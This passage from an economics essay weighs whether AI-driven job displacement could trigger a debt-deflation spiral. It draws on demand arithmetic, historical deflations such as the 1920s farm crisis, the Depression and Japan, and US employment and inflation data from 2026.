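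Suppose companies cut wages by $100 billion, of which workers would have spent $90 billion. The companies use $20 billion to buy AI, pass $30 billion on to customers as lower prices, and keep $50 billion as profit. Customers spend 90% of the $30 billion they save. Spending here includes new investment and taxes that the government spends.

| Who gets the $100 billion | Amount | Spent, if owners and AI suppliers spend 60% | Spent, if they spend 90% |
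|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | $30bn | $27bn | $27bn |
| AI suppliers | $20bn | $12bn | $18bn |
| Owners | $50bn | $30bn | $45bn |
| Total | $100bn | $69bn | $90bn |
| Shortfall | | $21bn | 0 |

If owners and AI suppliers together spend or invest 60% of what they receive, demand falls short by $21 billion, and by more once the businesses that lose those sales cut back too. The gap closes only if they spend or invest 90%, the same proportion as the workers. Buying existing shares or houses does not count, since it only passes the money to the seller.

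AI suppliers have recently been spending well above 90% of what they receive. Citi (2026) reported in September that the largest had issued more than $200 billion of debt to pay for their building. If suppliers spent $30 billion for every $20 billion they received, owners would have to spend only 66% of their profits to close the gap. If the building boom ended and suppliers spent just $12 billion for every $20 billion, owners would have to spend 102%. Profits may well therefore return to the economy during the boom but not afterward.

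Citadel Securities also argues from accounting that measured output cannot rise while total demand collapses, because everything an economy produces counts as consumption, investment, government spending or net exports. This is true, and it is a fair objection to Citrini's phrase "ghost GDP". But the accounts also balance when output and demand fall together. A factory that could make 125 cars but can sell only 90 will soon make 90.

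A slump can also occur without near-total replacement of workers. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a rise of three percentage points in owners' share of income is enough to cause one if the central bank leaves the real interest rate unchanged. Citadel Securities more plausibly expects governments and central banks to respond, but its case then depends on how well they do so.

### A boom that raises prices first

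For now, AI adds to demand because companies have to build data centers before they can save much labor. In *Infl-AI-tion Risks*, written for Citadel Securities, Flight (2026) expected this added demand to raise inflation. The price of computer memory had risen 660% since January 2025, and construction pay was growing at about 5.5% a year, well above the average for all workers.

Both pressures look smaller relative to the whole economy. Electronic goods make up only 1.7% of the basket behind the US consumer price index, so even a 10% increase in their prices would add less than 0.2 percentage points to inflation. Flight multiplied 2,873 planned data centers by 1,500 workers each to get 4.3 million construction jobs, but each project lasts about 18 months. If companies started the projects evenly over three years, only about half that many people would be at work at once, and many would move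 from one site to the next.

In a November 2025 survey reported in *Verif-AI-ng the Macro Consensus*, 71.9% of Citadel Securities' clients expected AI to be deflationary over the next two to five years. This view and the shorter-term one could both be right, since one concerns using AI and the other building it. But in *AI Will Displace…The Fed's View of Neutral*, the firm doubted that the gains would come soon enough to justify the interest rate cuts that Kevin Warsh's argument implies.

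For debtors, an inflationary boom followed by layoffs would be safer in one respect than layoffs that began with interest rates near zero. Inflation tends to keep rates higher, which hurts new borrowers but gives the central bank more room to cut if demand weakens later. In Eggertsson and Krugman's model, cheaper production helps only if the central bank has that room, and otherwise does harm.

### Falling prices and the borrower who keeps a job

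If AI eventually lowers prices, George Selgin's *Less Than Zero* (first published in 1997) offers an economist's argument for letting them fall. Under his "productivity norm", the central bank would prevent a drop in total money spending but let prices fall as goods became cheaper to make. Wars and bad harvests would raise prices temporarily. By one widely used measure, American productivity grew by 2% a year from 1948 to 1976. Prices nearly tripled over that period, whereas under the norm they would have roughly halved.

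Selgin argues that debtors have "no reason to complain" when prices fall because productivity has risen, although Fisher's theory makes falling prices look dangerous for anyone in debt. He uses an example that Samuel Bailey published in 1837, in which one person lends another £100 for a year and prices unexpectedly halve. If they halve because people are spending less, the lender gains what the borrower loses. If they halve because everyone can produce twice as much, the lender still gains, but the borrower repays the £100 from an unchanged money income that now buys twice as much.

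Kevin Dowd, another economist, asked what was so attractive about giving lenders a share of the gains. Selgin replies that if both sides had seen the gains coming, lenders would have asked for a share and borrowers could have afforded it. He imagines a £10,000 machine that earns £500 a year, or 5%. Improvements then raise its output by 4% a year. If prices fall to match, the machine still earns 5% in money but about 9.2% in goods, and so does a loan at 5%. If the central bank holds prices steady, the machine's money earnings grow and lenders will want 9.2% in money, so the borrower's real cost is the same either way.

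That works for loans that people sign knowing the policy, but people with existing mortgages borrowed expecting some inflation and rising pay. TheMoneyIllusion's *Some thoughts on Selgin's productivity norm* estimated that one version of the norm would mean deflation of about 2% a year in the United States, with workers getting their raises through lower prices. The borrowers in the earlier example owe three times their income at 5% interest. With flat pay, they would need net payments of 15% of income to hold their debt-to-income ratio steady, up from 3% when pay grew by 4% a year. They can probably manage this, since everything else is getting cheaper, but rising pay would no longer shrink their debt relative to their income.

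The norm also requires that total money income not fall. In the $100 billion example, it falls by $30 billion even when owners spend enough to close the gap, because the country buys the same quantity of goods at lower prices, while debts are unchanged. A central bank following Selgin's rule would have to raise spending by that $30 billion. If it succeeded, companies would sell more than before and would need some of the displaced workers back.

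Cheaper production does little for a borrower who loses their wage. Bailey's borrower can repay because he still has his income. Citrini's product manager has a mortgage that takes all of her new pay, so she could keep the house on what she earns only if everything else were free. Even if average real income rose by a quarter, her lender would still have a bad loan.

### What past improvements did to work

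Jordi Galí (1999) found in *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle* that hours worked fell at first when technology improved. He used national data on output and hours, and assumed that only technology can permanently change output per hour. This let him attribute any permanent change to technology and trace what happened to hours after each one.

*Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?* (Basu, Fernald and Kimball, 2004) reached the same result without Galí's assumption. Ordinary productivity figures rise in a boom partly because people work harder and machines run longer. The three economists estimated this effect industry by industry, using hours per worker as a guide to effort, and removed it. The remaining technology measure varied only about half as much as ordinary productivity.

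"Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?" (American Economic Review, 2006) answers "Yes" in its abstract, but it also found a later recovery. When technology improved, hours fell within the year, then rose with a lag of up to two years. Output hardly changed at first and grew strongly later.

If output hardly changes, a 1% improvement in technology must reduce the total use of labor and capital by roughly 1%, assuming output is proportional to inputs. Some of that reduction is idle machines and lower effort. Even if all of it fell on jobs, and labor made up two-thirds of costs, technology would have to improve by about 4 percentage points more than usual in one year to push unemployment from 4.3% to the 10.2% in the Citrini memo. This calculation extrapolates far beyond the data behind the estimates, but it indicates roughly how unusual AI would have to be.

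In the detailed results, household spending rose immediately, especially on houses and durable goods, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse in consumption. But business investment fell sharply at first, so companies did not quickly reinvest their gains as Citadel Securities expects.

Basu and colleagues think slow-moving prices are the most likely reason employment falls after technology improves. Until companies cut their prices, customers buy about as much as before, and companies need fewer people to make it. A central bank could prevent this by cutting interest rates, but it usually notices the improvement late. In Italy, technology improvements reduced work only at companies that rarely changed their prices, which supports this explanation. But according to a comment on *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle*, standard theory can produce the same fall in employment without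 slow-moving prices.

Other economists disputed that hours fell. Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Robert Vigfusson used Galí's method but entered hours per person as a level instead of a growth rate, and found that hours rose. Fernald's *Trend Breaks, Long-Run Restrictions, and the Contractionary Effects of Technology Improvements* traced the disagreement to long-run shifts in American productivity growth, which slowed in the early 1970s and sped up in the mid-1990s. The method can confuse such shifts with the effects of new technology. Once Fernald allowed for them, hours fell sharply whether entered as a level or a growth rate.

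The evidence therefore favors a short-lived fall in work, but it covers technological improvements of every kind, including many not meant to replace workers. Galí and Rabanal reviewed this research in *Technology Shocks and Aggregate Fluctuations* and also concluded that changes in demand, not technology, caused most of the ups and downs in output and work. Technology has seldom been the main cause of a slump, at least in the postwar United States.

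### Engels' pause

Pay may not recover even if hours do. In Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, output per head grew while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen named this the Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who had described it. According to Lichtenberg, the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky raised it in the week of Citadel Securities' reply as a way the Citrini scenario might still make sense. The Bank of America Institute had noted that month that recent productivity gains were going mostly to profits.

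The pause is good evidence that higher productivity does not soon raise everyone's pay, but much weaker evidence for a debt spiral. Output kept growing, so somebody was buying it, as Citadel Securities would predict. Workers whose pay stagnates can also keep making fixed payments, unlike those whose pay stops. Allen thinks a new pause began in the United States and Britain in the early 1970s. If so, American households have lived through it for half a century, including the mortgage crisis of 2008, without a fall in prices like the one Fisher described.

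## What past deflations did to indebted economies

Consumer prices have fallen often enough to test some of these claims. *The costs of deflations* (Borio, Erdem and colleagues, 2015), a Bank for International Settlements study, covers 38 economies from 1870 to 2013. It records 663 years in which a country's consumer prices fell and 3,024 in which they rose. About four-fifths of the deflation years came before the Second World War. The harm to debtors varied greatly with why prices fell, who owed the money and whether incomes fell too.

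### Growth with falling prices, 1873 to 1896

From 1873 to 1896 prices fell in Britain, the United States and much of Europe while output grew. This was partly the harmless deflation that Selgin describes, because railways, steamships and cheap steel had lowered the cost of making and moving goods. But prices also fell because money was scarce, as more countries were tying their currencies to gold and mining did not keep up.

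In the data that Borio and colleagues collected, long deflations between 1870 and 1913 lasted about seven years on average. Prices fell by 2.5% a year and output per person grew by 1.3%, which implies that money income per person fell by a little over 1% a year, or about 8% over a typical episode. Populations were growing, so total money income probably held roughly steady. If a debtor with an average income paid only the interest, their debt-to-income ratio would have risen by about 9%, which is unpleasant but seldom enough to ruin a borrower.

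Many American farmers did worse, because they had mortgaged their land and their crops sold at world prices. If prices fall by 2.5% a year for ten years, a farm has to sell 29% more to make the same mortgage payment. Only some farms could do that. In 1896 William Jennings Bryan ran for president on a promise to add silver to the currency, which would have raised prices and helped debtors. Bryan lost, but new gold from South Africa and elsewhere soon increased the money supply, and prices began to rise anyway.

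### The farm crisis of the 1920s

The American farm crisis of the 1920s is the closest precedent for technology, falling incomes and debt acting together. Crop prices soared during the First World War, and farmers borrowed to buy more land. Prices then collapsed in 1920 and 1921. Farmers' money incomes fell with them, as in Fisher's example of the wheat farmer, but their mortgages stayed the same.

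Rajan and Ramcharan (2015), in *The Anatomy of a Credit Crisis*, found that easy credit directly raised farmland prices during the boom. It also made land prices respond more strongly to good news about farming, so farmers took on more debt. When the news turned bad, land prices fell further and more banks failed in areas with more credit. Land prices and lending stayed unusually low in those areas for decades. When a bank sells a bankrupt farm, it also lowers the value of neighboring land, which secures the bank's other loans.

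At the same time, tractors were replacing horses and hired hands on farms and freeing land that had grown horse feed. *Mobility Constraints, Productivity Trends, and Extended Crises* (Delli Gatti, Gallegati, Greenwald, Russo and Stiglitz, 2012) argues that rising farm productivity helped cause the Great Depression. People don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so a bigger harvest can earn farmers less. Workers should then move to factory jobs, but moving costs money, and falling incomes left many unable to pay for it. They stayed, which held down farm wages and kept output high. Farm families bought fewer manufactured goods, and the slump spread to the cities.

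Suppose better machines raise every farm's harvest by 10%, and people will buy the extra food only if prices fall by 20%. A farm that used to sell $1,000 of crops now sells $880. Leaving aside the cost of the machines, it has $500 in running costs and a $200 mortgage payment.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Crop sales | $1,000 | $880 |
| Running costs | $500 | $500 |
| Mortgage payment | $200 | $200 |
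| Left for the family | $300 | $180 |

Sales fall by 12%, but the family's income after the mortgage falls by 40%. If moving to a city costs $250, the family can no longer pay for it out of a year's income. A farmer who refused to buy the machine would be even worse off, with sales of only $800. Farmers therefore face much the same problem as the firms in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, where each firm gains by automating but all of them lose when they all do it.

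AI-driven job losses could repeat several parts of this. Displaced professionals may have to retrain or accept low pay for years to move into other work. Their debts are mostly mortgages, and where many professionals live close together, home values depend on the same salaries that cover those mortgages. A family that owes more than its house is worth may also be unable to sell and move to where the jobs are.

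But crop prices fell mainly because wartime demand ended, rather than because of mechanization. They collapsed within about a year, while tractors spread over decades. The damage was also greatest where lenders had been most generous during the boom. An AI shock could hit mortgages that lenders granted cautiously to people with steady pay. House prices that owe less to a credit boom might also fall less.

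Farmers also owned what they sold, so cheaper crops cut their incomes directly. An office worker loses pay when an employer automates, whether or not the employer cuts its prices. Demand for food also responds unusually little to price. If legal advice became 20% cheaper and people bought 25% more of it, total spending on it would stay the same, though lawyers might not receive that money if AI did the work.

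Timing is the main weakness in the argument that farming caused the Depression. Farm prices collapsed in 1920, yet the rest of the American economy boomed until 1929. About a quarter of American workers were in agriculture when the farm crisis began, a bigger group than AI has yet displaced. Farm debt may have made the later slump worse, particularly by weakening rural banks, but it does not by itself explain why the slump came when it did. Many farmers got relief only with the Second World War, when crop prices rose and factories needed workers.

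### The Great Depression, 1929 to 1933

The years behind Fisher's arithmetic were the worst case on record, and the United States did far worse than most countries. Borio and colleagues compare it with the median of 15 countries, a group that includes the United States:

| | United States | Median country |
|---|---|---|
| Real output, 1929–1933 | Down almost a third | Down about 7% |
| Consumer prices, 1929–1933 | Down almost a quarter | Down about 18% |
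| Share prices, from their peak | Down 67% | Down about 51% |
| Output per head in 1938, compared with 1929 | 11% lower | 12% higher |

Prices fell only somewhat further in the United States than elsewhere, but output fell more than four times as far. Something besides falling prices must have caused much of the damage, most likely collapsing asset prices and repeated bank panics. This is weak evidence against Fisher, because he held that falling prices do great harm only where debts are already heavy, and the American collapse followed a credit boom.

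American output fell by almost a third and prices by almost a quarter, so national income in dollars roughly halved. A debt with none of it repaid would have doubled relative to income. Hourly factory pay fell by about a fifth, and unemployment rose from 3% to 25%. If pay elsewhere fell as much, total wages fell by almost 40%, even before counting shorter hours.

Those losses were very uneven. A factory worker who kept a full-time job could buy slightly more with an hour's pay in 1933 than in 1929, because prices had fallen a little further than wages. But any mortgage payment took a larger share of that worker's wage, and workers who lost their jobs had no wage to pay a mortgage with. Real hourly wages therefore did not reveal the crisis, and they do not reveal it in Grasselli and Nguyen Huu's model either.

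Economists still disagree about how much debt deflation contributed to the Great Depression. Ben Bernanke and Harold James, in a study that Borio and colleagues discuss, suggested that it might explain a large part of the fall in output that they could not otherwise account for. Allan Meltzer blamed tight monetary policy instead, and argued that falling prices should have helped by making people's cash worth more. Borio and colleagues call the evidence for debt deflation scant and anecdotal. American prices began to recover in 1933, when the government temporarily closed the banks and abandoned the gold standard, but output took much longer to recover.

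### Japan after 1990

In the late 1980s Japanese companies and property investors borrowed heavily as land and share prices soared. Both markets crashed in the early 1990s and left banks with enormous bad loans. Consumer prices began a long decline only in 1998, and by 2012 they had fallen by just 4% in total, or about 0.3% a year. That raised the real value of an unpaid loan by about 4%, which was far less serious than the fall in the value of the land securing it.

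Japan's growth was weakest before the deflation. According to Borio and colleagues, its output per person rose by 6% between 1991 and 2000, compared with 26% in the United States. From 2000 to 2013, when Japanese prices were mostly falling, output per person rose by 10% in Japan and about 12% in the United States. Japan's population was also aging quickly, and its output per working-age person grew by more than 20% after 2000, about twice as fast as in the United States. The American figures include the 2008 crisis, but Japan was also ahead on this measure from 2000 to 2007, with growth of about 15% compared with 8%.

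Japan's national income in yen stagnated and was lower in 2012 than in 1997, because the prices of what the country produced fell further than consumer prices. Companies spent years paying down their debts while the government ran large deficits, which replaced some of the lost spending. Unemployment never rose much above 5%, and lasting inflation returned only in the 2020s.

Japan had heavy debts, falling prices and interest rates near zero, all the conditions for a debt-deflation spiral, but prices never fell quickly. This is fairly good evidence that a rich country can keep such a spiral under control. It is much weaker evidence that a country could do so during rapid AI-driven job loss, because most Japanese workers kept their jobs and the heaviest debts belonged to companies, which could repay them gradually out of profits. A household whose main earner has lost a well-paid job usually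 doesn't have enough income to repay its debts gradually.

### China since 2023

China's recent deflation also followed a property bust. Developers had borrowed heavily, families had put much of their savings into apartments, and the market turned down in 2021. Factories kept expanding while households spent cautiously, so companies cut prices to win customers. By one broad measure, prices across the economy fell for three years. The deflation ended in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China consumer inflation slows, factory prices show sign of peak* (2026).

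China's total money income kept growing throughout, because output grew by about 5% a year and prices fell by much less. This is the main difference from America in the 1930s. Families who lost work or took pay cuts found their mortgages harder to pay, but falling prices alone did not raise the average borrower's debt relative to income. Yu (2026) reported in *China’s Third-Quarter GDP Growth Edges Up to 4.5%* that output in the third quarter of 2026 rose by 4.5% from a year earlier and by 6% in money terms, the fastest growth in money terms since early 2022.

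Chinese consumer demand explains little of the recovery in prices. In October 2026 consumer prices were 0.7% higher than a year before and factory prices were 5.7% higher, according to Xinhua's *China's consumer prices maintain mild recovery in October* (2026). Gasoline added about 0.63 percentage points to consumer inflation. Data storage, computers, tablets and phones added another 0.26 points, partly because AI companies want the same components. Together these add up to more than the whole increase, so everything else became slightly cheaper on average, although much of that decline was in food.

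Events abroad have made energy more expensive, and AI is raising the price of electronics in China as it is in the United States. These price increases don't help a Chinese family with a mortgage unless its pay rises too. Pay has been rising on average. Lu (2026) argued in *前三季度物价温和修复，中国经济通缩论可以休矣*, a commentary on a state-run website, that talk of Chinese deflation should end, partly because household income per person had grown by 4.4% after inflation in the first nine months of the year. But Lu acknowledged that domestic demand was too weak and that factories were still cutting the prices of consumer goods, by 1% over the same months.

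China's property bust has eased but not ended. In October, new homes cost 0.1% less than a year earlier in the four biggest cities and 3.6% less in smaller "third-tier" cities (Xinhua, *Major Chinese cities continue to see narrowed home price declines in October*, 2026). Investment in property fell by 20.6% in the first nine months of the year (Xinhua, *Major Chinese cities report narrowed home price declines in September*, 2026). Many homeowners' wealth has kept shrinking even though consumer prices have risen.

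### Do falling prices usually bring slumps?

A handful of episodes can't settle whether deflation itself does harm, so economists have compared many countries. Atkeson and Kehoe (2004), in *Deflation and Depression*, studied inflation and growth in 17 countries over more than 100 years and found a link between deflation and depression in the 1930s but virtually none at other times. Economists including Bordo and Filardo (2005), in *Deflation in a Historical Perspective*, called the milder cases "good" deflation, meaning that output grows well while prices fall. The label is less useful for forecasting than for describing the past, because nobody can be sure a deflation is good until they have seen what happens to output.

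Borio and colleagues reached a similar result with more countries. Their figures for average yearly growth in output per person show how unusual the 1930s were:

| Period | Years when prices fell | Years when prices rose |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 1920–1928 | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| 1929–1938 | −0.8% | 3.5% |
| 1947–2013 | 3.2% | 2.7% |

Most postwar deflations were brief. Borio and colleagues classify only four as persistent, two in Japan and one each in China and Hong Kong. Four cases are too few to show that persistent deflation has become safe.

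After the 27 postwar house-price peaks that could be studied, growth in output per person slowed from 3.1% a year in the five years before the peak to 0.3% in the five years after it. When consumer, house and share prices were considered together, falling consumer prices no longer went with significantly slower growth, even between the wars. A house-price peak still did, reducing total growth over the following five years by about 10 percentage points.

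Borio and colleagues also tested whether debt makes deflation worse, as Fisher claimed. They found no sign of this for consumer prices, but private debt did make falling house prices more harmful when credit had grown unusually fast. They estimate that a house-price peak lowers growth over the next five years by about 8 percentage points when credit is on trend, and by about 11 points when credit is above trend by 10% of GDP.

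They suggest that the size of the losses explains the difference. In the 2008 crisis, Americans lost about $9.1 trillion on housing and $11.3 trillion on shares. If consumer prices had instead fallen by 1% a year for three years, the real value of American public and private debt would have risen by about $1.1 trillion, including $0.4 trillion owed by households. Creditors would also have gained what debtors lost, whereas no lender gains when a house loses value.

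That comparison applies only to mild deflation. The $1.1 trillion figure implies total debt of about $36 trillion. If prices had fallen by almost a quarter, as they did in the Depression, the real value of that debt would have risen by about $11 trillion, roughly as much as Americans lost on shares.

### Why the averages may mislead

The most serious challenge to these studies concerns their oldest price data. Kaufmann (2020), in *Is deflation costly after all?*, argued that errors in 19th-century price records lead economists to mistake some inflationary years for deflationary ones, and vice versa. In the uncorrected data, American industrial production grew by 2 percentage points less in deflationary years than in inflationary years. Correcting for the errors widened the gap to between 4.5 and 7.6 points. Kaufmann also found that deflation was associated with weaker economic activity in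 Britain.

Such errors shrink the measured gap in growth between inflation and deflation years. Suppose industry grows by 6% in years of inflation and not at all in years of deflation, and there are equally many of each. If poor records put a third of each group's years in the other group, measured growth averages 4% in "inflation" years and 2% in "deflation" years, a gap of 2 percentage points instead of the true 6.

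This weakens the case that 19th-century deflation was harmless, though it does not show that falling prices caused the weakness, since a slump can also lower prices. Industrial production was also only part of the economy, and many people still farmed.

In *Moderate Inflation and the Deflation-Depression Link*, Benhabib (2006) raised a different objection to Kehoe and Atkeson's result. Very high inflation is bad for growth, so including it in the data can hide the harm that deflation does. If growth improves as inflation rises from −5% to 3% but worsens after that, a straight line fitted to all the data may be nearly flat. When Benhabib allowed the relationship to curve, higher inflation was associated with higher growth in the range from deflation to moderate inflation.

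The house-price result is hard to interpret because, in Fisher's theory, falling prices do much of their harm by bankrupting borrowers and forcing them to sell land and shares. If a test estimates the effect of falling land and share prices separately, that estimate may include damage that began with falling consumer prices. When Borio and colleagues left asset prices out, the estimated slowdown four years after interwar consumer-price peaks rose from 4 percentage points to about 12, though only the two-year estimate was clearly different from zero. In most countries, consumer prices had begun falling years before the Depression, while house and share prices peaked just before it, which supports their view that asset prices did more of the damage.

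Borio and colleagues' test of Fisher's claim about debt is weaker than it may sound. They left out growth figures affected by the world wars, so the five-year test could use only five consumer-price peaks from the interwar years, which matter most for the theory. They call this test exploratory and warn that debt is now much higher relative to income than in most of the past they studied. The result gives some reason to doubt that mild deflation is dangerous for debtors, but little reason to dismiss the risk of a repeat of the 1930s.

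None of these studies directly tests the danger AI might pose, a loss of pay concentrated among people with large mortgages. The 1920s are a better guide to that danger than the studies' averages. Land prices collapsed and local banks failed in heavily indebted farming areas while the country as a whole prospered. House prices in cities with many displaced professionals could likewise fall even if consumer prices kept rising.

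## Are jobs, wages and prices moving as the spiral requires?

For automation to start a debt spiral, many people would have to lose jobs or pay faster than new work appeared. The losses would have to fall on people who spend and borrow heavily, since lenders lose little when someone without debts is out of work. Prices or total money incomes would also have to fall. Otherwise, debts would get easier to carry for most people who kept their jobs. Official US figures for late 2026 show little sign of any of this, although young people are finding less work in the occupations most exposed to AI.

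### Few layoffs and little hiring

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The unemployment rate still fell to 4.0%, because the labor force shrank by about 178,000 people. The drop in jobs is not statistically significant, since a monthly change has to reach about 122,000 to be so, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), which covers October. Before November's figures came out, employers had been adding an average of 86,000 jobs a month in 2026, up from 9,700 in 2025, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026).

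A low unemployment rate can hide displacement if people give up looking for work. The labor force has shrunk by 1 million in a year, and retirement and lower immigration could explain part of that. But in October only 448,000 people had stopped looking because they thought there were no jobs for them, about the same as in August. Unemployment was 2.6% among people aged 25 and over with a bachelor's degree, the group of most concern in the Citrini memo. Employers in professional and business services had added 269,000 jobs since October 2025.

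They were also advertising more jobs. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reported that openings in October rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. Total hires, however, fell by 104,000 that month, to 5.365 million, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). Job postings are weaker evidence than hires, and AI may have weakened them further by leading employers to post jobs they are less serious about filling. The same doubt applies to the 11% rise over the year in postings for software engineers that Citadel Securities cited against the Citrini memo in February.

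Employers lay off only about 1% of workers a month, which is close to the lowest rate on record, but unemployment can rise a long way without more layoffs. For unemployment to reach the memo's 10.2% by June 2028, the number of unemployed people would have to grow by about 550,000 a month. A rise in layoffs of about a third could do that, and so could a 10% fall in hiring if nothing else changed. In practice hiring would have to fall further, since people quit less often when they can't find another job. A spiral that started with a hiring freeze would first hurt people who were already out of work, and most of them are not the well-paid borrowers in the memo.

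### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of displacement has appeared in hiring. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They rank occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect, then compare employment since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By June 2026, employment at the firms in the data had grown by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed group. They conclude that there has been no widespread displacement.

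Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with 15% on the same measure in July 2025. About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that a fifth of these young workers lost their jobs. Most of the change came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and base pay did not fall. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks rather than to help them work.

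Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused these patterns. The gap shrinks when they allow for differences in education between occupations, and it is wider among ADP's clients than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT. Tucker's study of government records found a 12.4% relative decline for workers aged 22 to 24 by mid-2025, but attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. Similar declines followed the recessions of 2001 and 2008. In Denmark, young workers' employment did not fall more at workplaces that encourage staff to use AI. AI probably explains some of the American gap, particularly since the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, but nobody has shown how much.

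Even if AI caused all of these job losses, they are about the least dangerous kind for lenders because few 23-year-olds have mortgages, though they may borrow and spend less later. Experienced workers owe far more, and their employment has grown about as fast in AI-exposed occupations as in others.

### How much displacement the studies could have missed

Most studies of workers of all ages have found no clear fall in employment linked to AI. Meng and Chen asked how large a fall these studies could have missed. They used surveys from late 2024 to mid-2026, in which employed Americans aged 18 to 64 reported using generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours and saving 1.4% to 2.2% of all their working hours as a result. Meng and Chen then supposed that employers had reduced employment by the full share of time saved. A company whose 100 employees each saved 2% of their time would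 have ended up with 98.

They tested this by using the government's monthly household survey to re-estimate a comparison by the Budget Lab, a research center at Yale. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment grew about 1% more in more exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, but the true difference could plausibly lie between 5% less growth and 8% more. If employers had turned all the saved time into lower employment, the more exposed occupations would have grown by roughly 4.6% less, which is just inside that range.

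Meng and Chen express the result as employment lost per unit of time spent using AI:

| Comparison | Largest loss the data allow | Loss if all saved time became lower employment |
|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab, re-estimated | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Chandar, re-estimated | 0.45 | 0.35 |

In both rows, the data can't rule out the loss Meng and Chen imagined, a bigger loss, or no loss at all. In the first row, the largest loss the data allow is only slightly bigger than the imagined one. Meng and Chen made several of their choices about method after seeing results, and a reasonable change to those choices could lead the data to rule out the imagined loss in that row.

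If employers had cut 2.2% of Americans' 164 million jobs and the studies had missed it, 3.6 million people would have lost work. If none of them had found other work, unemployment would be about two percentage points higher than otherwise. That would be a serious loss, but unemployment would still be far below the memo's 10.2%. The calculation leaves out AI agents that do a job from start to finish, which do not appear in the surveys because they save no employee's time.

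Unemployment gives a tighter limit. Meng and Chen also estimate that, from November 2022 to January 2026, unemployment rose by about 0.2 percentage points more among the most exposed workers than among less exposed ones, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to about 0.6 points. This would miss people who stopped looking for work, but a wave of layoffs among experienced professionals would probably have pushed the figure well above that range.

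International comparisons are less informative. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) finds that when a country's AI hiring is unusually high, its employment growth tends to be 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points lower, but argues that this link is not evidence of displacement. Even at best, the smallest effect its method could detect is 0.7 points a year, which is larger than any documented effect of earlier automation.

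The most informative null result comes from Denmark, where Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and matched the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers said that AI saved them about 3% of their time. Yet Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in pay or hours, and their estimates rule out average effects larger than about 2%. Their records end before AI agents were in wide use, and Danish employers may not respond as American ones do.

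### Pay is rising more slowly than prices

American hourly pay rose by 3.0% in the year to November while inflation was about 3.7%, so an average hour's pay buys a little less than it did a year ago. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, said wage growth was the slowest in more than five years, Rainey reported.

A fall in real wages does less harm to a household with a fixed mortgage, because its mortgage payment doesn't rise with prices. The household in the earlier examples takes home $80,000, pays $20,000 on its mortgage and lives on the other $60,000. If its pay rises by 3% and prices rise by 3.7%, it has $62,400 left after the mortgage, and the goods that used to cost $60,000 cost $62,220. It can buy slightly more than before, although its real wage has fallen.

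Total pay matters more than hourly pay for the country's debt-to-income ratio. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' index of total weekly wages paid by private employers rose about 4.5%, from 204.2 in October 2025 to 213.3 a year later. A debt spiral requires incomes to shrink, but in the United States they are currently growing. Under Mason and Jayadev's rule, borrowers who owe three times their income at 5% interest, and whose incomes grow by 4.5% a year, can keep their debt-to-income ratio steady if their payments exceed their new borrowing by 1.5% of income. If their incomes shrank by 2% a year, as in the earlier example, their payments would have to exceed their new borrowing by 21% of income.

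But workers are probably getting a smaller share of output. The 4.5% rise in total pay is very little after inflation, while output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% from July through September. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labor share for nonfarm businesses at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, then the lowest since records began in 1947. Most of the decline since 2000 came before generative AI existed, so AI cannot be the main cause. The memo has the labor share falling to 46% by 2028, a much faster decline than any on record.

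The British job market looked weaker at the end of 2025, with unemployment at 5.2% in the last three months of the year, according to the Office for National Statistics. Consumer prices rose by 3.4% in the year to December. Employers had also faced a higher payroll tax and minimum wage since April 2025, so it is hard to tell how much of the weakness came from AI. Whatever the cause, Britain had rising unemployment without deflation, which is closer to Richard Murphy's forecast than to Fisher's theory.

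### Consumer prices are not falling

US consumer prices rose by 0.6% in September and 0.4% in October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). The bureau has no official figure for the year to October 2026 because it did not collect prices in October 2025, during a government shutdown. *Inflation Rate Flirts With 4% as Prices Keep Climbing* (Rainey, 2026) reports that analysts put the figure at about 4%. The latest official yearly rate was 3.7% for September, according to EconoTimes' *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month* (2026).

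Much of this inflation has nothing to do with AI. Gasoline cost 37.4% more than a year earlier, after the conflict with Iran made energy more expensive. Given gasoline's weight in the index, that adds about 1.1 percentage points to inflation. Everything else in the index still pushed prices up by almost 3%, and rising rents and other housing costs accounted for over 30% of October's increase.

Used cars cost 3.3% less than a year earlier, and the whole index fell by 0.4% in June because energy prices dropped sharply, though one month's fall is not deflation. AI may also be lowering the prices of products such as legal work, accounting and business software, which a consumer index barely covers because companies buy most of them. If so, the savings have not yet lowered the prices that households pay by enough to offset increases elsewhere.

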